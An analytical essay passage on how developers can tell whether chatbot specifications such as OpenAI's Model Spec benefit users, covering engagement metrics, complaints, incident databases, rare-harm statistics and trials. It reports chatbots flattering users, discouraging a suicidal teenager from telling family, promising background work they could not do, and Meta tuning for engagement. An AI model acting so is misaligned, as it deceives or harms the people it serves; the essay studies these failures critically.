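These biases come from real users, so they support part of the argument that Williams and colleagues made with simulated users. Meta responded by keeping the predictions out of reinforcement learning, which reduced the pressure at that stage but not at others. It still used two of the predictions, for thumbs-up reactions and continued conversation, to help choose which replies to train on. It also still judged every release by engagement.

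Nie and colleagues describe Meta's product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' welfare, such as loneliness, sleep or satisfaction with the time spent. They did track safety violations, needless refusals, preachy language and performance on academic tests. The models improved on some of these measures. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, so pursuing engagement did not make everything else worse. However, version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model on which Meta had built it.

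Meta compared its reward model's scores with engagement and discovered that the reward model had failed, but it had no similar measure for checking engagement itself. This limits what can be learned from version 12. The published results would look the same even if some of the extra use of versions 13 and 14 came from people who would have been better off elsewhere.

### Do return visits show that ChatGPT is useful?

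OpenAI, by contrast, has publicly committed not to optimise responses for revenue or non-beneficial time on site, in a section called "No other objectives" that it added to its Model Spec in September 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

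The commitment, as OpenAI summarised it in March 2026, covers optimising responses, which plainly includes training. It should also cover choosing between candidate models by how often users return, since that choice determines which responses people receive, but a company could read the commitment more narrowly. The summary does not mention using engagement to decide what goes in the Model Spec.

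OpenAI pays attention to return visits, and late in 2025 it set itself a usage goal. In the August 2025 post, it defended its attention to return visits by saying that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", but that people who return daily, weekly or monthly show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also argued that its interests match its users', because people who get real help will want to subscribe for the long term. The same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company that wanted only to maximise time on site would have little reason to introduce.

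Return visits are a reasonable but incomplete measure of whether a chatbot helps people. Counting them does not reward a chatbot for dragging out a conversation, and a paying customer can cancel. For much everyday work, a person who keeps returning has probably found the tool helpful. But people also return for other reasons, and some who benefit have no need to return.

| | The user benefited | The user did not benefit |
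|---|---|---|
| Returns | A programmer whose bugs get fixed faster | A lonely person who has stopped seeing friends |
| Does not return | A patient who now understands a test result | A student who received a wrong answer |

A count of return visits does not distinguish between the two cases in the top row, and it misses both in the bottom row. OpenAI ran into this problem with HH. The people who sent Sam Altman ecstatic emails in March 2025 were presumably among ChatGPT's most loyal users.

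### Can a company judge the Model Spec by engagement?

Engagement data can provide only limited evidence about whether OpenAI's Model Spec works, because some of its rules should reduce engagement if they work. A model that follows the section on respecting real-world ties may encourage a lonely user to call a friend, and the user may then spend the evening with that friend instead of ChatGPT. If usage fell after OpenAI introduced such a rule, the rule might be working, or the model might have become tiresome. A rise would be just as ambiguous. Judging rules by engagement also risks circularity, because if OpenAI kept only the rules that didn't reduce usage, it would abandon its commitment to user benefit whenever the two conflicted.

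Engagement, like ratings, is better evidence when users can easily check the result. If programmers stopped using ChatGPT for debugging right after an update, something probably went wrong, though the fault might lie in the model rather than in a rule in its specification. The same decline among people who use ChatGPT for company could be good or bad, so a single figure for all users would mix useful evidence with ambiguous evidence. Engagement is also better evidence when the company has not been trying to raise it. Once a team has chosen several models in a row for their return rates, a high return rate mostly reflects that selection.

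## What do complaints and incident counts reveal, and what do they miss?

Ratings and return visits are plentiful, but they rarely show what went wrong in a conversation. Complaints are scarcer but more informative. If a user writes that a chatbot's code erased a spreadsheet, the developer has a specific fault to investigate. Such complaints occasionally also give the developer reason to reconsider a rule in the model's specification.

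### Looking for faults in unhappy conversations

Many dissatisfied users never file a complaint, but their displeasure often shows in what they type. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes using reasoning models as "AI judges" to detect it. The judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and the findings are grouped by theme. OpenAI uses mood only to decide where to look and does not train models to improve it, so this signal should avoid some of the pressure that corrupts ratings.

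Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec than other conversations. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, and most of the conversations that worsened may contain no violation. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, for example, about 4% of those that worsened would, and the remaining 96% would have worsened for other reasons, such as bad news the user shared.

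The individual cases are more instructive than the ratio. One user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows, so the user lost the data. Sheahan points out that this fault would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't run the code and reported the result. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but couldn't. A third grew annoyed after ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same kind of question, which wouldn't be a problem in any single reply.

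Sheahan published seven examples and compared each with the Model Spec. Five broke it, one was borderline and one probably complied. In the example that probably complied, a user wanted help rewriting a message that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money but then wrote a polished plea. OpenAI treats such a case as possible misuse by the user, which falls under its usage policies, but someone else might see a gap in the Model Spec. Sheahan writes that the findings can help reveal "possible gaps" in the Model Spec, but she does not identify a rule that OpenAI changed because of them. So far, the published evidence is mostly about whether models follow the Model Spec.

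The judges found the gift-card conversation only because the user sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The person who might have lost money wasn't part of the conversation, and the judges would probably have missed a calm scammer. A search that starts from worsening mood is also likely to miss people who feel good while a chatbot misleads them, such as the users who sent Sam Altman ecstatic emails in March 2025.

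### What a user's correction adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that developers need users' comments even if AI judges can find faults by reading conversations. They had a model plant four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail, in answers to 500 difficult questions. Two models, including the one that had planted the errors, then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 samples from real conversations.

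| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (a small model), real conversations | 26% | 53% |

When the errors were planted, a comment explaining how to fix the problem raised Gemini's success rate by about 9 percentage points, while one stating only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3. A thumbs-down is like the second kind of comment, so a company that only counts negative ratings misses most of what a dissatisfied user could have told it.

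Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare pairs of revisions in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real conversations. It tended to favour answers with better style over those with corrected substance.

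The lower figure may be unreliable because the researchers used another automated judgement to decide which revisions of real answers had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers. The agreement was much stronger for planted errors. The researchers are also speculating when they claim that users supply information missing from a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and a more capable AI judge might catch some of what the one tested missed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI judges will notice a fault as readily when no user has pointed it out.

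Only some corrections are relevant to a specification. A model that screened the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, like a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Thousands of such requests might justify having a model ask about diet, but they wouldn't justify a rule that all recipes must be vegan.

### From a harm to a complaint

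A harm produces a complaint only if the user notices it, blames the model and takes the trouble to report it. Two equally common harms can therefore produce very different numbers of complaints. The figures below are invented.

| | Code that deletes data | Flattering business advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who notice the harm | 95% | 20% |
| Share of those who blame the model | 90% | 25% |
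| Share of those who complain | 20% | 10% |
| Complaints | 1,710 | 50 |

A developer that ranked problems by complaints would consider the faulty code 34 times as serious as the bad business advice, although both harmed the same number of people. The share of harmed users who complain can also change over time. If a widely read article about flattery doubled the share of users who blamed the model, complaints about bad business advice would rise from 50 to 100 even if the advice stayed the same.

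Official complaints capture an especially small share of the problems users have. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reports that a records request to the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, turned up 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year when hundreds of millions of people were using it. Some complainants had trouble cancelling a subscription or had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites. Others described mental health crises, a dog that became sick after its owner followed feeding advice, and skin burns after bad instructions for cleaning a washing machine. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints in a commission database for several major AI companies combined, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These complaints could alert a developer to a danger it had never thought to test for, but they are too few and too mixed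 to show how common any danger is.

Users may also disagree about whether a behaviour is worth complaining about. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, read a selection closely, and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophantic behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive feelings.

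Some critics said that ChatGPT endorsed every business idea they proposed, including deliberately bad ones, and others said that it fed their health anxiety. One user lost all motivation for a project after realising that ChatGPT's encouragement had been flattery. Defenders dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem described the same validation as support, and some credited it with saving their lives. A commenter who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for recognising the courage it takes to seek help. Two users argued about a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce although it never challenged her. One saw this as worrying flattery, and the other thought it was exactly what she needed.

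The near tie between positive and negative comments is not a reliable measure of how users overall felt, because word lists can misread sarcasm and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit differ from those who simply use it. More importantly, a complaint count would have recorded only the critics, and it would have missed many of them because users had other ways to deal with flattery. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing it, while some users learned to skip the compliments and others moved to a competitor.

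Even a perfect count of both camps would not settle whether OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is right. The people who value constant validation might be those it helps most or those most dependent on it, and a forum post is poor evidence of which group they belong to. Noshin and colleagues favour adapting a model's agreeableness to the context. This is a reasonable proposal for a specification, but they did not test whether it would make users better off.

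### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Incident databases collect reports from many sources instead of relying on a single company's complaints. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor automatically gathers news stories and uses language models to classify them. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

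*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well the volunteer database and the OECD's monitor cover the harms that occur. At the time, the volunteer database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. An event enters either database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as a cause, records it and reports it, and if the database then picks up the report and classifies it as within scope. The databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers and least likely to include slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources.

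The volunteer database also depends on what a small group of people read. Of the 5,866 reports it had received, 123 named contributors had submitted 4,932, mostly after coming across an article. The OECD's monitor groups stories about the same event only within a four-day window, so an incident can appear several times if newspapers cover it again months later.

Other studies that use these databases describe similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion seldom produce a distinct event to report. None of its incidents includes a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. Incident counts for famous and obscure developers therefore differ partly because famous developers get more publicity.

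Publicity also distorts trends, and can do so in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each routine failure less newsworthy. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the study. Companies' own disclosures have another bias, since a company that invests more in detection will find more incidents to disclose.

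Incident counts lack a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reported harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, people report more, detection improves, or use doubles. Regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but no comparable public figure exists for most uses of AI.

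The choice of denominator can change the apparent trend. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures the risk per conversation, because the volume of AI news is a poor guide to how much people use AI.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the rate at which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. They based their estimates on OpenAI's published figures, user numbers and different chatbots' shares of web traffic.

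| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of such conversations | 60% | 33% |

Entries in the monitor rose almost tenfold, and the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the estimated rate of harm fell by almost half. A reader could conclude from the incident count that developers' rules were failing badly, or from the rate that safeguards were improving. Both conclusions could be partly right, since more people may have been harmed even as the average conversation became safer.

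The totals in the millions are probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and they took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations. OpenAI selected those conversations because models were likely to fail them, and it warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. The downward trend is more credible than the totals, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. Even so, the study's model gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to no clear classification.

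The volunteer database shows how much a count can depend on a few entries. Its assessed harm for the same question rose from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that were not single events, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A company that publishes an estimate can therefore have a record that looks thousands of times worse than that of a competitor that publishes nothing.

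New laws will fill only part of the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents, but it does not require authorities to publish or combine the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a few leading developers. Neither law would produce a public rate of problems such as harmful flattery.

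### OpenAI's estimates and the New York Times's cases

A large developer can calculate such a rate because it has the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
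| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, and one person can appear in more than one row. The percentages for users are several times those for messages because most people in distress also write about other things. A company or a critic can therefore make the same problem sound smaller or larger by choosing which percentage to cite.

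Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. In the investigation that described the HH launch, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Dividing these cases by 560,000 would not give a meaningful rate, because the two counts measure different things.

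| | OpenAI's estimate | The newspaper's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone whose messages contain possible signs | People known to have had a crisis |
| Period | A typical week | Many months |
| Method | Analysis of a sample of conversations | Journalists' inquiries |
| Model in use | GPT-5, after August 2025 | Often GPT-4o, in spring and summer 2025 |
| Role of ChatGPT | Any conversation with it | The crisis unfolded during conversations with it |

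OpenAI's figure is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some users would have developed psychosis or mania without it. To know how many cases the product caused or worsened, researchers would need to know how the same people would have done without it. The figure could also be too low. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

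The newspaper's count is a minimum, because journalists can confirm only the cases they learn about, and a person who recovers at home may never tell anyone. But individual cases contain details that a percentage lacks. After the parents of a teenager who had died sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. This suggested a problem with the model's behaviour rather than the wording of a rule, and short test prompts might never have revealed it.

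OpenAI could not have made its estimate much earlier because, for most of the period the newspaper investigated, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. A low internal count of self-harm or distress cases in spring 2025 would therefore not have been evidence that they were rare.

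In the October post, OpenAI also estimated that recent updates had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines on these subjects by 65% to 80%. This estimate measures how closely responses followed the guidelines, not how users fared. Whether a response is good is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

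### How much data do rare harms require?

Rare harms are difficult to measure even for a company with access to every conversation. Suppose a developer examines a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of some serious harm. The true rate, p, might still be above zero. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.000003, or about 3 in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases examined. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 2,400 harmful conversations a week. The calculation assumes that the developer would recognise every harmful conversation it examined. If its reviewers missed half of them, the limit would double to 6 in a million. The same arithmetic applies to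 simulated deployments, in which a developer tests a model on realistic conversations before releasing it.

When cases do occur, false alarms become the main difficulty. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags nine in ten of those users) and a specificity of 99.9% (it correctly passes 999 in 1,000 of the others). Among a million users:

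| | Users | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 700 | 630 |
| Without signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 alarms, or about 39%, are correct. A company that published the share of users flagged would report 0.16%, more than double the true figure. If specificity fell to 99%, only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

The company could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates exactly, but a small mistake in those rates can change the corrected estimate a lot. If it believed the specificity was 99.95% when it was 99.9%, its corrected estimate would be about 0.13% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector in the October post, but it warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

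False alarms matter less if the company wants only to compare two models, because they should affect both groups in an A/B test alike. But the test must then be very large. For a test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size) and the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

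Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. If the current model's rate is 0.07% and the new model raises it by a tenth, to 0.077%, n is about 2.35 million. The company would then expect about 1,650 affected users in the current model's group and 1,810 in the new model's, so its conclusion would rest on a difference of roughly 165 people. Detecting a fall of a tenth takes about 2.13 million users per group.

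These figures assume a perfect detector. With the imperfect one described above, false alarms would add noise to both groups, and detecting the same rise would take about 6.6 million users in each. A doubling of the rate would be much easier to detect, requiring about 34,000 users per group with a perfect detector.

OpenAI could run a test with several million people in each group, since that is only a small percentage of its users. Most other developers could not, nor could outside researchers. A developer that tests an update on 100,000 people and sees no increase in signs of psychosis can rule out a very large increase, but it could easily have missed a 10% rise. At ChatGPT's scale, a 10% rise would mean another 56,000 people showing such signs in a given week.

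## How long does it take for the evidence to arrive?

Even a test on several million users can detect a harm only if the harm appears before the test ends. Meta tested each new version of its chatbot for seven days, so it could not have seen an effect that took a month to develop. Complaints and incident reports have no cut-off, but they can arrive long after the conversations that prompted them.

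### Five stages of delay

Before a harm can lead to a better model, it has to develop, and someone has to notice it and identify its cause. If the cause is a flawed rule, the developer then has to revise the specification and train a new model on it. Two problems OpenAI faced in 2025 show how much the total delay can vary. One was the flattering tone of HH, the April update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew. The other was ChatGPT's effect on people who were isolated, suicidal or prone to delusions.

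| Stage | HH's flattering tone | ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| The harm develops | Within a single reply | Often over weeks or months |
| Someone notices | Within hours of the release | March 2025, when strange emails reached Sam Altman |
| Someone identifies the cause | In outline, by 2 May 2025 | Still in dispute in October 2026 |
| The developer revises the specification | No revision needed | 27 October 2025 |
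| The developer releases a different model | 28–29 April 2025, by restoring an old one | August 2025 (GPT-5), with a further update in October |

The first problem lasted about five days, from release to rollback. In the second, about seven months passed between the emails and the Model Spec's new guidance on delusion and mania. Lawyers were still filing cases a year after that.

OpenAI did not go through the stages in order. GPT-5, which validated users less, became the default model before the company published the new guidance. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, but here the text seems to have followed the model. The company has not said what prompted the guidance, so the seven months between the two events may not measure how fast it responded to the first.

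### From the first emails to the courts

Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger much earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees argued in 2020 about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The distress of Replika's users gave OpenAI a reason to look for similar harm from ChatGPT, but it could not show how ChatGPT would affect anyone, because Replika was another company's product and ran on an older model.

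Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails of March 2025 put the new behaviour "on our radar". That month a California teenager, Adam Raine, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and he died in April. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, so it was unlikely to learn of such a case unless somebody reported it.

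By June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was presenting his team's work on vulnerable users to the rest of the company. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. On 26 August, Raine's parents sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the same day OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. GPT-5 was already in use, so the lawsuit could not have influenced its design, but it may have hastened the October update, which OpenAI said made the model better at recognising distress and calming a conversation.

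In October psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o to check whether the changes had worked. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation, although OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. Evidence about the product's appeal arrived at least as quickly. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore came under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing before anyone could know how the safer model affected people over a year.

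The lawsuits have progressed more slowly than the models have changed. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven of them asked California's courts to handle eight cases together, including the Raines'. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped 12 cases in one proceeding and froze most activity in them until a trial judge was assigned. Adam Raine's father had opposed the grouping. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and himself. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the California judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, nearly a year after the Raine lawsuit was filed.

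The number of cases was still growing that autumn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI mainly of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it tried to build dependency. On the same day, lawyers filed four more suits for individuals and expect those suits to join the California proceeding. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

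Much of this delay is procedural. A court sets out to decide whether a product was defective or its marketing deceptive, and whether that injured particular people, not to evaluate a specification. But lawyers can compel a company to hand over records and its employees to testify, and the plaintiffs anticipate in their petition terabytes of data and numerous depositions. The courts may eventually establish what OpenAI knew in spring 2025 better than any outside researcher could. Their findings will be about an old product, however. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, says its claims in the coordinated cases are about the design and deployment of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

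### Which model, and which rules?

Delay makes confounding worse because other influences keep changing while the evidence accumulates. Suppose someone began confiding in ChatGPT in early March 2025 and had a breakdown at the end of October. Over those months, the default model changed from an older version of GPT-4o to GG, then to HH for a few days, back to GG, and then to GPT-5, which OpenAI updated in October. The company also published new versions of the Model Spec in April, September and October. Studying thousands of such users would not separate these influences, because the changes reached all of them in the same order and at about the same time.

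A company may replace a model before the harms from its conversations come to light. Suppose a company replaces its model every 120 days and each harm comes to light d days after the conversation that caused it. If the harmful conversations are spread evenly over the model's time in use, the share of harms that come to light while that model is still running is 1 − d/120, or zero once d reaches 120.

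| Days until the harm comes to light | Share that appear under the model responsible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 90 | 25% |
| 180 | 0% |

A company that attributed every new report to its current model would nearly always be right about an irritating tone, but always wrong about a harm that took six months to appear. In 2025, for example, Raine's parents sued in the month that GPT-5 came out, and at least seven more cases had followed by mid-November. A chart of lawsuits by date would have made GPT-5 look more dangerous than GPT-4o, the model the plaintiffs were complaining about. Dated conversation logs can correct this error if the company or the user still has them.

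The specification adds a further lag. If the behaviour a rule describes reaches users three months after the rule is published, and a resulting harm takes another six months to come to light, the first evidence about the rule arrives nine months after publication. OpenAI published four versions of the Model Spec in a slightly shorter period, between mid-February and the end of October 2025. By the time the evidence arrives, staff may already have rewritten the rule for other reasons.

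The delay matters less for rules that stay the same, such as OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. Evidence that arrived in the autumn could still have tested that rule if the spring models had followed it. They didn't, so OpenAI had evidence about the effects of breaking the rule and hardly any about the effects of following it.

### Trials that lasted weeks

Researchers can keep the model fixed and follow the same people over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a trial in autumn 2024 (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

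The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst results after four weeks. The coefficients below relate daily time spent to each final score, adjusted for the person's initial score.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.04 |

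All four were highly statistically significant, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot.

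The randomised comparisons are more reliable, but they also need careful interpretation. Voice users ended the trial less emotionally dependent than text users (by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one), and these advantages faded with heavier use. The analysis adjusts for time spent, but the voices themselves affected that time. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.35 with text. The differences in dependence therefore compare voice and text users at equal use, and don't measure the overall effect of assigning people to a voice.

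The trial also provides little evidence about the most serious cases. Its participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, while some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe used ChatGPT for many hours a day. The trial lasted only 28 days, but the research took far longer. OpenAI's new voice mode prompted the research in May 2024, and the paper is dated 25 March 2025. OpenAI released GG two days later.

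Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with the comparison groups that the earlier trial lacked. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot at all. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, while users of the neutral one rated theirs at 5.70.

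That difference is 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect would be too small to notice in any one person's life but could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). It did not detectably change how much time they spent with other people.

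Signals collected after each session would instead have favored the sycophantic model. Users found its conversations more helpful than the neutral ones and felt better afterwards, and they felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by. The 54.6% who chose to continue with the sycophantic model were in a separate group that had only brief chats. Nobody has yet shown that the people who prefer such a model are the ones whose social satisfaction suffers.

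Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance. Three of their four primary outcomes, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no significant difference from the neutral group. They also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. They ran the experiments between January and April 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

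Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave that question open. They compare their results on emotional well-being with those of recent longitudinal studies, which covered similar periods. A year-long trial would give better evidence, but ChatGPT's default model might change several times before the results were available.

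### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

A company that can't wait a year for a result can use a surrogate outcome, but the surrogate has to meet a demanding condition that the statistician Ross Prentice set out for medical trials in 1989. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate, so that once we know a person's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the late outcome any better.

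Suppose a company uses time spent with friends as a surrogate to predict loneliness a year later. This works for comparing two chatbots only if they affect loneliness entirely by changing how much time people spend with friends. If one chatbot also makes friends seem less understanding, it could increase loneliness without changing the surrogate. Something close to this happened in the three-week experiment, where the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction with social contact without reducing the amount of it.

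The relationship between the surrogate and the late outcome must also hold for the people and product under study. If a company found that GPT-4o users who return daily are doing well a year later, it could not assume the same about daily users of a model that gives people different reasons to return.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed using many early measurements instead of one. Their surrogate index is a prediction of a person's late outcome from these early measurements. A researcher first estimates how the early measurements predict the late outcome, using older data that contain both. The researcher then runs a new experiment, collects only the early measurements, calculates each participant's index and compares the groups' averages. Athey and her co-authors tried the method on a job-training programme in California. With employment data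 from the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

For a chatbot, suppose that older data (invented here) give this prediction of life satisfaction after a year:

Index = 5 + 0.2F + 0.1T

F is the number of days a week a person sees friends, and T is the number of tasks the chatbot helps them finish each week. A new model raises T by 1 and lowers F by 1. A company that looked only at tasks would expect satisfaction to rise by 0.1, but the index falls by 0.1. Including several measurements makes the index more likely to cover each way the model affects people, though it still misses any effect that nobody thought to measure.

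A surrogate that fails can add error or, worse, get the direction of an effect wrong. In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate do better in the long run, yet the treatment makes the long-run outcome worse. In this invented example, each model has 100 users. The surrogate is whether a user feels supported after a week, and the long-run outcome is whether the user is doing well after a year.

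| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who feel supported | 50 | 70 |
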